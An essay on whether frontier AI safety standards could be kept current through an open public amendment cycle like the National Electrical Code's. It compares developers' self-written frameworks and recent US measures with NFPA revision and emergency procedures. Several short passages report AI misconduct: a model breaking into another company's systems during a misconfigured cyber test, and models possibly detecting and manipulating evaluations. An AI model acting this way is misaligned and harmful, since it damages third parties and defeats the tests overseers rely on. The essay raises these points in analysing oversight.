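# Could Safety Standards for Frontier AI Models Be Kept Current by an Open Public Amendment Cycle?

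## The proposal and the rules that govern frontier models now

Most electrical wiring in American buildings has to meet the National Electrical Code, a book of safety requirements that a private body, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), reissues every three years. Anyone may propose a change. Committees vote on the proposals, states and cities turn the resulting text into law, independent laboratories test the equipment, and local officials inspect the finished work. One proposal would copy this arrangement for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. A written safety code for these models would be reissued on a schedule, anyone could propose changes to it, and independent laboratories would certify models against it.

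A case from the summer of 2026 suggests what an entry in such a code might look like. In early August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that an outside firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model unintended internet access. Irregular described this as the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

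Under an open code, anyone who read about the two cases could have proposed the text of a new rule, for example that no cybersecurity evaluation may begin until the tester has confirmed that the machine has no route to the public internet. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A committee would have had to vote on the proposal and give its reasons. If it passed, the rule would apply to every developer under the code, including those that had not yet had such an accident.

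### Who does what in the electrical code

Insurance, electrical and architectural organisations together issued the first edition of the NEC in 1897, according to IEEE's overview, *National electric code*. The NFPA has sponsored the code since 1911. Nineteen code-making panels and a correlating committee revise it, and they worked through 3,745 proposals and 1,625 public comments for the 2014 edition, according to *The National Electrical Code (NEC)* by ESFI, an electrical safety foundation that campaigns for the code. The NEC is a consensus code, which means that committees whose members represent different interests write it under published rules on openness, balance, voting and appeal.

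The NEC is also a model code, a text that a private body, the NFPA, writes for governments to adopt. It differs from a statute, which only a legislature can enact or change, and from an agency rule, which officials write within powers that a statute gives them. The NEC becomes enforceable only where a state, county or city adopts it, often with local changes. A product standard covers how a manufacturer must build a device and what tests the device must pass, while the NEC covers how an electrician installs it.

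Since its 2008 edition, the National Electrical Code has required tamper-resistant wall sockets in new houses. These have an inner shutter that opens only when something presses on both sides at once, so a child with a hairpin cannot reach the live parts. A committee wrote the requirement, and a legislature, or an agency or council with delegated powers, adopted the edition that contained it. An independent certification laboratory, such as Underwriters Laboratories, tests the socket against a product standard and licenses its mark to the manufacturer if the socket passes. An inspector, whom the codes call the "authority having jurisdiction", checks the installation on site. An insurer pays if the wiring burns the house down, which is presumably why insurers helped to found the code. They still have people on its committees.

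Companies with products to sell also sit on those committees, but they share the vote with others and do not inspect their own work. The developer of a frontier model does most of these jobs itself.

### Developers write and amend their own rules

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the time, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI. By July 2026, nearly three years later, Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them since February. The electrical code goes through about one edition in three years.

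Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing the company. Anthropic commits to publishing the new text by the day it takes effect and to logging what changed. The procedure does not give outsiders a vote or a right to see drafts.

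Anthropic has used this freedom to clarify, tighten and loosen its policy. It issued version 3.1 partly because readers had noticed that its threshold for AI speeding up AI research could be read in two ways, as Anthropic (2026) recorded on its page of policy updates. This was a form of public comment, though the company could have ignored it. Version 3.2 tightened oversight by letting the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it changed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

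The company gave reasons both times. It wrote that the three-month interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks that the security standard addressed. These reasons may well be sound, but the company was deciding whether to relax requirements that it had to meet itself, and an outsider who disagreed had nowhere to take the objection.

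The largest change came in February 2026 with Version 3.0, which separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It kept some conditional promises, including one to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat a year earlier. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

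These clauses are probably the best argument the companies have produced for a common code. A requirement that applies to every competitor removes the reason for dropping it, at least where the code applies. Anthropic reaches roughly this conclusion, writing that third parties should ideally judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and that in the shorter run standards-setting organisations or auditors might do so voluntarily.

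OpenAI's revisions raise a different problem, which is that a company can stop tracking a hazard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its safety framework, covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version also covered persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objected that the first version's "critical" level described persuasion too powerful for any societal response to handle, and that a developer should track such risks long before they become problems. Google DeepMind, by contrast, revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025 and added harmful manipulation in the September revision.

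Then, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain to regulators how its practices match Californian and European legal requirements. One of its four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, the hazard OpenAI had dropped thirteen months earlier. Outside requirements seem the most likely reason for including it. A committee with outside members might also have dropped persuasion, but it would have had to publish the objections and answer them.

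Self-written rules do have one clear advantage, which is that a company can act under them faster than any code committee does. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The evaluations were from the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before.

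### What Washington has added

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He ordered several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

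The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a new model and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The access period fell by two thirds between drafts, and the public had no opportunity to comment.

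The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves the electrical code as a national standard, singled out the benchmarking process as the part of the order most relevant to people who write standards (*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026). That process is also the part least like the electrical code, because nobody outside government can propose a better threshold if the threshold is secret.

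In early August the leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting, and the administration decided not to publish it. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the two terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it. People who otherwise disagree on most things criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears an arbitrary and burdensome outcome, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors.

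The next step was at least public. On September 29, 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it under a grander title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. It runs to about a page plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

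1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
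4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the same article that the company leaders had drafted the principles. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, but Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, a signatory, called the pact only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

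Unlike the electrical system, the Joint Commitment provides for inspectors but gives them no code to inspect against. An external auditor must judge whether a company's controls work, but each company chooses its own controls and the four points include no common measure of "working", so two auditors could pass two companies on quite different grounds. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees this as a path towards a self-regulation standard. If those meetings produce a shared text, five developers and their main chip supplier will have written it, unless they invite others in.

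### Borrowing from older standards, and four tests

The idea of learning from older safety standards has been part of the AI safety debate since at least 2023, when a public call went out for case studies of standards in other industries. An immediate objection was that in many fields with good standards, people already roughly agreed on what counted as safe and how to check it. Nobody knows how to check whether a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

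One answer is that a standards committee does not have to agree. If its experts can find no method for showing that a system is safe enough, the system has no way to comply with the standard, and where the law makes compliance a condition of sale, it stays off the market. A strict standard can work this way, but it relies on the law, because under a voluntary pact the developer would be free to release the system despite the deadlock.

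Whether an open amendment cycle would improve on the present arrangements depends partly on its speed, independence and binding force. The code has to cover a new hazard while the models that pose it are still in use, and Anthropic rewrote its policy five times in less than five months of 2026. People who do not profit from a lenient rule need enough votes to block it. Otherwise the process will be captured, meaning controlled by the interests it is meant to constrain or by those who profit from its rules. A developer that ignores the code must also face some consequence.

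Finally, the proposal depends on someone being able to measure the risks that matter, and the developers' own records are not encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since revised its definition of that kind of threshold twice, and it warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Better voting rules or a stronger statute could fix a code that is slow, captured or unenforceable, but neither would supply a test that doesn't yet exist.

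## How an amendment passes through the electrical code

The National Fire Protection Association revises each of its codes on a fixed timetable, called the revision cycle, which ends with a new edition. A proposed change must pass two rounds of drafting and voting in a committee. Opponents can then challenge it before the association's members, and after that on appeal. A proposed rule about electric car chargers went through nearly all of these steps for the 2026 edition of the National Electrical Code but was rejected on appeal.

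The rule concerned ground-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the power when current leaks out of a circuit, for instance through someone's body. The code has required them at sockets for plug-in car chargers since 2017, according to a task group's history of the rule, which Caldwell circulated in *NEC CC Proposed TIA No. 1892 Final CC Ballot Results* (2026). Code-Making Panel 12, the committee that handles vehicle charging, wanted to require them for permanently wired chargers too.

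### Two drafts

A cycle opens with public input. Anyone may propose a specific change before a closing date, with reasons and any supporting data. For the 2026 code, this stage ran from January 1 to September 7, 2023, according to *2029 NEC Revision Cycle*, a timetable from RVIA, the trade association of recreational vehicle makers. People submitted 3,933 inputs, according to EC&M's *Top 25 Changes in the 2026 National Electrical Code* (2025), about 5% more than for the 2014 edition.

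Some of them came from governments. Minnesota's labor department reported submitting about 40, many of which the panels accepted (Minnesota DLI, 2025). Others came from individuals. In *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*, a post on an electricians' forum, brycenesbitt (2025) traced one dispute over ground-fault protection to a single input from another forum member. That member later asked the panel to undo its decision, because nobody had substantiated it.

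The panel responsible for the relevant part of the code meets, considers every input and drafts the changes it wants, which the association calls first revisions. Panel members can also draft changes that no outsider proposed. A simple majority is enough at the meeting, but each revision then goes to a written ballot with two thresholds. More than half of all members eligible to vote must support it, as Shea noted in *NFPA 70 Second Draft TC Ballot Final Results (A2016)* (2016). The other threshold is two thirds, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), and the association's rules exclude abstentions and missing ballots from that calculation. On a panel of 22 with three ballots missing and no abstentions, a revision needs 13 votes. A revision that misses either threshold does not appear in the first draft.

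The association publishes the first draft together with every input and the panel's response to it, so even proposers whose inputs are rejected get a public answer. The panels made 1,507 first revisions for the 2026 code. Because one revision can address several inputs or none, the 38% ratio of revisions to inputs is not an acceptance rate.

Anyone may then comment on the draft. The comment period was ten weeks in 2013, but is seven weeks for the 2026 and 2029 editions of the electrical code. The 2026 draft drew 1,800 comments. Commenters can support, attack or reword what is already under discussion, but it is too late to propose new ideas, as Clary told the fire alarm trade in *Fire Side Chat*.

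If a panel cannot deal with a comment in time, it can mark it "reject but hold" and return to it in the next cycle. One comment proposed deleting the words "to be installed" throughout the code as redundant, and NFPA has carried it over as an input for the 2029 edition. Comments on the 2026 draft closed in August 2024 and the 2029 edition is due in September 2028, so even a simple wording change can take four years.

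After the comment period, the panel meets again, answers the comments and writes second revisions, which must pass the same two-part ballot. There were 894 second revisions for the 2026 code, and Second Revision No. 7875 included the charger rule.

A correlating committee checks that the panels' texts fit together but does not rule on technical merit. It made 239 revisions of its own across the two drafts, according to EC&M's *Download*. In January 2025, Daniel Buuck of the National Association of Home Builders complained to this committee that a panel had rejected his comment without fully answering his reasons. According to NFPA's minutes, the chairman replied that the issue was technical and so outside the committee's powers, and Buuck was encouraged to use the other routes open to him. He did, and that spring his comment became a motion for the members' meeting.

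### Who holds the votes

To keep ANSI's approval of the electrical code, the association must meet ANSI's requirements. Under the January 2025 edition (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, without undue financial barriers. A standards body may not reserve committee votes for members of a particular organisation. It must announce its work in time for others to respond, and it must tell each objector in writing what it did with the objection and why. Committee members must see any unresolved objection and have the chance to change their votes.

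ANSI also has a balance rule, which limits the share of committee seats that any one interest may hold, usually to one third for safety standards. A standards body must consider at least three categories of interest (producers, users and people with a general interest) and may add others, such as insurers, labor, regulators and testing laboratories. NFPA prints a letter code after each panel member's name, for example M for manufacturers, L for labor and E for the officials who enforce the code. ANSI classifies consultants by whoever pays for their participation, so an interest can't get around the limit by paying consultants to take seats.

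The balance rule is less strict than the one-third figure suggests. ANSI describes the figure as the historical criterion and can approve an alternative. If a committee lacks balance, the standards body must try to recruit members from the missing interests, and nobody has to test whether one interest dominates unless someone complains in writing. Practice also varies a lot between standards bodies, and *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition of balance.

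The limit's effect also depends on how a body draws the categories. ANSI forbids creating a category to evade the limit, but evasion would be hard to identify in AI, where a chip designer, a cloud provider and a model developer could each ask for a separate category, even though Google is all three.

Even with a strict one-third limit, an industry has considerable power to block changes. If manufacturers hold seven seats on a panel of 21 and everyone votes, the other 14 members make up exactly the two thirds needed to pass a revision. They must be unanimous to pass one that all the manufacturers oppose, so the manufacturers can block it by persuading just one of them. The manufacturers would need seven allies to pass a revision of their own.

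ANSI would accept less agreement than the association requires. In ANSI's example of a consensus vote, a majority of members vote and two thirds of them, excluding abstentions, approve. On a panel of 22, eight votes in favor could be enough, while the association would require at least 12.

### Motions, appeals and issue

Once the second draft is out, an opponent has about four weeks to file a notice of intent to make a motion. The opponent can ask the association's members to reject a revision, for example, or accept a comment the panel turned down. Some motions are open only to certain people. One filer, for instance, needed a commenter's permission to revive part of that person's comment.

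The Standards Council oversees the process and issues the codes. A small committee of its members reviews the notices. According to the magazine Electrical Contractor, the committee checks only whether they follow the rules. A notice that passes becomes a certified amending motion. The members may vote only on these motions and on any follow-up motions that a successful one makes necessary. A standard that draws no certified amending motion skips the meeting and goes to the council.

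For the 2026 electrical code, the committee certified 63 motions, which NFPA (2025) listed in its report for the June 2025 meeting. Many were duplicates, and grouping them leaves 32 separate questions. Thirty-seven of the 63 motions concerned vehicle charging. Twelve people, including representatives of the repair company iFixit and the consumer group U.S. PIRG, filed the same motion against one revision on that subject. Five filers, including Tesla and Rodney McGee of the University of Delaware, asked the members to reject the revision that contained the charger rule.

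At the meeting, the committee's chair gets three minutes to reply to a motion. Members may then speak for three minutes each, usually for about half an hour in all. A simple majority of the members present decides the motion, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*. If the motion would add or change text, it generally goes back to the committee, where it needs a two-thirds vote. If it only restores the previous edition's text, it needs no committee ballot.

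This makes it easier to remove a new requirement at the meeting than to add one. In June 2026 the members voted on 22 motions on various codes and passed eight (NFPA, 2026). Four of the eight needed no committee ballot. The closest vote, on the fuel gas code, was 117 to 116, and a few dozen people could swing most of these results. Trade groups know this, and NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) told the sprinkler industry's representatives how to vote. That is legitimate, but companies have also packed the meeting with people recruited for a single vote.

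Anyone dissatisfied with the result can appeal to the Standards Council. The deadline after the 2026 meeting was July 15, less than three weeks after the results were posted. If the council rejects a complaint about procedure, the complainant can then appeal to ANSI.

The charger dispute reached the council in August 2025. The appellants argued that the panel had not justified the rule and that the rule conflicted with UL's product standard for chargers, which already required equivalent protection. The council overrode the panel's vote and agreed to remove the clause, as the electrician Willie Snyder reported on a trade forum. The council had also received technical evidence of a hazard. Because a charger's built-in protection and a ground-fault breaker trip at different levels of leakage, the breaker could cut off a charge needlessly and strand a driver who had no access to the breaker.

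The evidence of a hazard makes this look more like a correction than like manufacturers using an appeal to remove a rule they had failed to stop on a balanced panel. However, the task group that later described the hazard included two of the appellants. Either way, the council can overrule a panel on a technical question, so who sits on the council matters at least as much as the balance of the panels beneath it.

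### From the last proposal to the new edition

NFPA 1192, the standard for recreational vehicles, is now in the same annual 2028 revision cycle as the electrical code. The table combines the dates RVIA published for the 2029 edition of NFPA 1192 with the members' meeting and issue dates from the electrical code's timetable.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Public input closes | June 3, 2026 | – |
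| Association posts first draft | March 24, 2027 | 294 |
| Public comment closes | June 2, 2027 | 70 |
| Association posts second draft | March 1, 2028 | 273 |
| Notices of motions close | March 29, 2028 | 28 |
| Association posts certified motions | May 10, 2028 | 42 |
| Members begin voting | June 22, 2028 | 43 |
| Standards Council issues the edition | about September 18, 2028 | 88 |

The new edition comes out 838 days, or about two years and three and a half months, after the last day to propose a change. The wait could be shorter if nobody files a valid motion, because the standard would then skip the members' meeting.

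The two public windows after the input deadline, for comments and for notices of motions, take only 98 of those days. The two drafting stages take 567, about two thirds of the total. In these stages, volunteers have to meet, write, vote in writing and, for the electrical code, wait for the correlating committee. Most of the savings in a faster cycle would have to come from drafting, since cutting the public's time to respond would save little time.

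The electrical code takes somewhat longer, and its timetable has been lengthening. Public input for the 2026 edition closed 735 days before the planned issue date. Input for the 2029 edition closed on April 9, 2026, 893 days before its planned issue date, an interval about five months longer.

The wait is also longer than these intervals for anyone who misses a deadline. Suppose an electrician discovered a hazard on September 8, 2023, the day after input closed for the 2026 edition. The next window opened on September 30, 2025, and the resulting edition is due in September 2028. By the ordinary route, a rule addressing the hazard would take five years to get into the code, and states would still have to adopt the new edition.

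After the accident with Meta's model in August 2026, a rule that test machines must have no route to the internet would also have missed the April deadline for a code on this timetable and been held until the following edition, in about 2031. ANSI also allows "continuous maintenance", under which a standard is always open for comment.

### Emergency amendments

The association can amend a code between editions when a change cannot wait, using what it calls a tentative interim amendment. NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment Ballot* (2021) lists grounds that count as an emergency. An amendment qualifies if it would correct a previously unknown hazard or lessen a known one. It also qualifies if it would fix an error that the committee overlooked or a conflict between two NFPA standards, even if the error or conflict endangers no one. A company can also argue that a new edition harmed its product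 by oversight or without adequate safety justification. This ground appears in a proposal circulated within IEEE 802, a group that writes networking standards.

A proposer first needs written agreement that the amendment should go forward. The association then publishes it for comment while the committee votes, and passes along any comments it receives, as NFPA (2023) explained in a memo to one of its fire code committees. Members vote separately on whether the change has technical merit and whether it is an emergency. Each question needs the support of more than half of all eligible members and three quarters of those who take a side. *NFPA 70 Proposed TIA No. 1357 Preliminary TC Ballot Results* (Caldwell, 2018) reports one such vote on Code-Making Panel 13, in which 22 people were eligible and three did not return their ballots. With no abstentions, each question would have needed 15 votes,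 two more than an ordinary revision.

The higher threshold of three quarters lets seven manufacturers on the panel of 21 described above block an emergency amendment without allies, because the other 14 members make up only two thirds of the panel. The Standards Council reviews the whole record, however, and can depart from a panel's view, as the charger case showed. Even so, under a frontier AI code with the same rules, developers holding a third of the seats could usually delay an urgent requirement until the next edition.

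An amendment from the spring of 2026 gives an idea of the speed. Kenneth Crawford, of the chemical company Chemours, noticed a wrong cross-reference in section 270.50, which concerns the metal parts in the ground that an electrician must connect to a building's grounding system. During the revision, a panel had planned to add another type of grounding electrode to a numbered list, which would have moved the later entries down by one. The panel dropped the plan but forgot to change the cross-reference back. According to EC&M's *TIA Proposed for 2026 NEC Regarding Grounding Electrode Systems*, Crawford warned that the error might lead an inspector to demand a connection to buried metal far from the building.

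Comments on the proposal closed on March 5. According to NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026), the Standards Council issued the amendment on April 15, and it took effect on May 5, 61 days after comments closed. An amendment the previous summer, which banned ground-fault interrupters between certain motors and the equipment that powers them, was slightly faster. Comments closed on July 22, 2025, according to Health Facilities Management's *Codes & Standards*, and the rule took effect 49 days later, on September 9, according to NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2025). An uncontested emergency amendment probably takes three or four months, including the time needed to publish a proposal and collect comments.

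Contested tentative interim amendments (TIAs) tend to fail. In January 2026 a Department of Homeland Security laboratory proposed requiring a clearly marked emergency shutoff for permanently connected car chargers, except at one- and two-family homes, according to EC&M's *TIA Proposed for 2026 NEC Regarding Emergency Shutoff Requirements* (2026). After 14 public comments, Panel 12 rejected the proposal both on its technical merit and on whether it addressed an emergency, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *TIA on Emergency Disconnects for EVSE*.

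The same panel then rejected an amendment meant to resolve the rest of the dispute over ground-fault protection. After the council deleted the charger clause, inspectors still disagreed, sometimes within the same jurisdiction, about whether another section of the code required interrupters for permanently wired chargers. A task group set up by the council proposed a minimal clarification in the spring of 2026. The correlating committee found no conflict with the rest of the code by eight votes to two, the minimum needed. But Caldwell also circulated a member's comment that the amendment had already failed at the panel. One of the two dissenters wrote that the matter belonged in the normal cycle, whose deadline for new proposals had passed on April 9. By July the association was taking comments on three more emergency proposals, one of them again about vehicle charging equipment, according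 to EC&M's *Several New TIAs Proposed for the 2026 NEC*.

NFPA explains in its newsletter that an emergency amendment is tentative because it has gone through only part of the usual procedure, and interim because it lasts only until the next edition of the code. The association therefore turns each one that passes into a public input for the next cycle. For instance, an amendment to the fire code that the council issued in August 2023 returned the following year as Public Input No. 12, and NFPA noted that the committee had to reconsider it. People who had only a few weeks to respond the first time get a full comment period, and the committee can improve or drop a rule it wrote in a hurry.

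## How quickly the codes took in new hazards

The two years or more between the last proposal and a new edition are only part of the delay. Before anyone proposes a rule, usually someone has to be injured or a test has to produce alarming results, and an engineer has to find a fix. After the vote, a committee sometimes gives manufacturers another two or three years to prepare. The histories of particular hazards give a better idea of the total delay.

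### Ground faults, one room at a time

The ground-fault interrupters at the centre of the car charger dispute first entered the code because of swimming pools. A leak of as little as 0.006 amperes is enough to trip one, according to *What is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission.

The code gained an article on pools in 1962, as Electrical Contractor reports. Interrupters went on sale the same year, according to *History of GFCI requirements in the NEC*, a post on an electricians' forum. Smoot and Bentel, of Underwriters Laboratories, published *Electric Shock Hazard of Underwater Swimming Pool Lighting Fixtures* in 1964, and Dalziel published *Electric Shock Hazards of Fresh Water Swimming Pools* in 1966. Dalziel studied six serious accidents, five of them fatal, tested commercial light fittings in five university pools at Berkeley, and gave electric shocks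 to dogs in a private pool. The 1968 edition of the code made interrupters compulsory for underwater pool lights.

Six accidents and some laboratory work were enough to prompt this quick change, probably because the cause was plain and a device that dealt with it was already for sale.

The rest of the house took much longer. The 1971 edition covered outdoor sockets, but only from January 1, 1973 (brycenesbitt, *In which version of the NEC were GFCI devices first required?*). Bathrooms followed in 1975, garages in 1978, kitchens in 1987 and laundry sinks in 2005. Manufacturers had been selling an interrupter built into an ordinary socket since 1972, 33 years before the code covered laundry sinks. A faulty appliance and a wet hand are about as dangerous in a laundry as in a bathroom, so the committees can hardly have been unaware of the hazard. It seems more likely that they argued about cost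 and nuisance again for each room.

The code could take in a new hazard within one cycle when a government agency pushed for it. In September 2002, staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission were writing to the vending machine trade association about protecting customers from electrocution, according to a list of the staff's work on standards (CPSC, 2008). The code required ground-fault circuit interrupters for vending machines from 2005.

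Agencies writing their own rules were not obviously faster. West (1979) recounts in *Compliance Guide* that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, deliberated for more than three years and held several public hearings before it issued a rule on ground-fault protection at construction sites, which took effect in February 1977. This single rule took about one full code cycle.

### Arc faults and solar roofs

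Arcing is sparking across a gap in a circuit, such as where a nail has pierced a cable or a screw has worked loose. It can start a fire without drawing enough current to trip an ordinary breaker. The 1999 edition of the code required a new device, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, on circuits that supply bedroom sockets, but the requirement did not take effect until January 2002.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff wanted to go further and proposed arc-fault rules for other household circuits for both the 2002 and 2005 editions. For 2005 they also proposed a rule for houses whose owners replace the main electrical equipment, which would have covered some of the older wiring.

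Home builders have long argued that the devices cost too much for the number of fires they prevent, and fire statistics have not settled the matter. A fire often destroys the wiring that started it, so investigators may have to guess at the cause. The requirement also began with new houses, where wiring fires are rare, so even a device that worked perfectly would take decades to visibly change the national figures. The committee acted mainly on engineering evidence that arcs start fires and that a device can detect arcs, and it had to accept that nobody could check the benefit for a long time.

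Solar panels generate current whenever the sun is shining, so a firefighter who cuts the power to a building may still meet live cables on the roof. The code had a ground-fault rule for rooftop arrays by 1990, but the 2014 edition was the first to require a "rapid shutdown", which brings the cables down to a safer voltage within seconds. Rooftop solar was rare for most of those 24 years, so the delay was less serious than it looks. Underwriters Laboratories published tests of the danger to firefighters in 2011, and the rule appeared in the first edition for which the committee could realistically have used them. The 2014 rule left the wiring within the array live. The 2017 edition added a requirement for that wiring, which took effect in 2019.

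### Grid batteries

A grid battery consists of racks of lithium-ion cells, often in a container the size of a lorry trailer. A failing cell can overheat its neighbours until they fail too, which engineers call cascading thermal runaway. The failing cells also give off flammable gas.

At 17:48 on April 19, 2019, someone reported a suspected fire at McMicken, a two-megawatt battery site in Arizona, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Arizona battery fire's lessons can be learned by industry*. A hazardous-materials team opened the door at about 20:01. Three minutes later the gas inside exploded and seriously injured every member of the team, according to McKinnon and DeCrane's *Four Firefighters Injured In Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion*.

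McKinnon and DeCrane, who were studying injuries and near misses among firefighters, noted that the McMicken battery site complied with the codes in force when it opened. It opened before the first draft of NFPA 855, the standard for installing such batteries. The site relied on Novec 1230, a gas that floods the container and puts out ordinary fires. According to Utility Dive, its manufacturer, 3M, publicly acknowledged in 2017 that the gas could not stop cascading thermal runaway. A committee was already working on NFPA 855 at the time, but the site still had its old system when it exploded two years later.

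Also in 2017, Underwriters Laboratories published the test method UL 9540A. The laboratory forces a cell into thermal runaway and checks whether the failure spreads, first through a module, then through a complete unit and, if necessary, through a mock installation. It also measures the gas released. A fire engineer uses the data to decide how far apart the units must stand and how to vent them, since the method does not give a simple pass or fail.

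The first edition of NFPA 855 came out a few months after the explosion. The utility, Arizona Public Service, asked the consultancy DNV GL to analyse the accident and published the results in July 2020, according to its page *Equipment failure at McMicken Battery Facility*. BEST Magazine reports that one of the recommendations was for standards to address cascading failure directly. Acknowledging it in an annex did not oblige anyone to prevent it, because annexes are advisory.

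LG Chem, which had supplied the cells, replied that the standards of the day had not required it to stop failures spreading from module to module, and that new ones required measures to control the spread. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account of the older rules agrees with McKinnon and DeCrane's. People from LG Chem also took part in the NFPA 855 committee. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, passed on an expert's advice that a fire engineer should review the UL 9540A data for each site (*Battery Storage Cascading Thermal Runaway*, 2021).

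The second edition of NFPA 855 followed in 2023, but the association's general fire code was about to reprint passages from the first. The fire code's committee had held its last drafting meeting before the new battery text was available. A consultant, Robert Davidson, proposed an emergency amendment to add the new wording, which Yee (2023) circulated as *NFPA 1 Proposed Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA) No. 1711*. Under the old text, the people guarding a damaged battery were to put out any fires. The new text changed their job to watching for escaping gas as well as flames, with a note that they were not expected to fight fires. This was a sensible response to McMicken, but four years later it still needed a special procedure to get into the fire code. The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 added large-scale fire tests, in which testers burn a whole unit to see whether its neighbours catch fire.

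### Hoverboards

The fastest response was to hoverboards, the self-balancing scooters that became a popular Christmas present in 2015. Some of their lithium batteries caught fire in homes that autumn and winter. By February 2016 Underwriters Laboratories was testing boards against new requirements, UL 2272. That month the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned manufacturers and importers that it would regard boards that did not meet UL 2272 as defective.

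UL, a product-testing laboratory, could write safety requirements for hoverboards without a vote by an electrical code committee, and turn them into a full consensus standard later. It already knew a good deal about batteries and chargers. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission had legal powers over unsafe goods, so the requirements mattered to sellers almost at once. The commission could also act on hoverboards that people already owned, and in July 2016 companies recalled about half a million.

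The table compares the cases. For requirements marked "on adoption", the effective date depended on when each state or city adopted the new edition.

| Hazard | Product on the market | Documented harm or warning | First text of the rule | Rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock from underwater pool lights | by 1962 | studies in 1964 and 1966 | 1968 edition | 1968, on adoption |
| Shock at outdoor sockets | early 20th century | long before 1971 | 1971 edition | January 1973 |
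| Shock at laundry sinks | early 20th century | long before 1971 | 2005 edition | 2005, on adoption |
| Arcing in house wiring | late 19th century | long before 1999 | 1999 edition | January 2002 |
| Live cables on solar roofs | by 1990 | tests in 2011 | 2014 edition | on adoption; stricter rule in 2019 |
| Explosion of grid batteries | by the mid-2010s | warning in 2017, explosion in 2019 | first edition of NFPA 855, 2019 | on adoption |
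| Hoverboard fires | by 2015 | late 2015 | early 2016 | February 2016, by federal warning |

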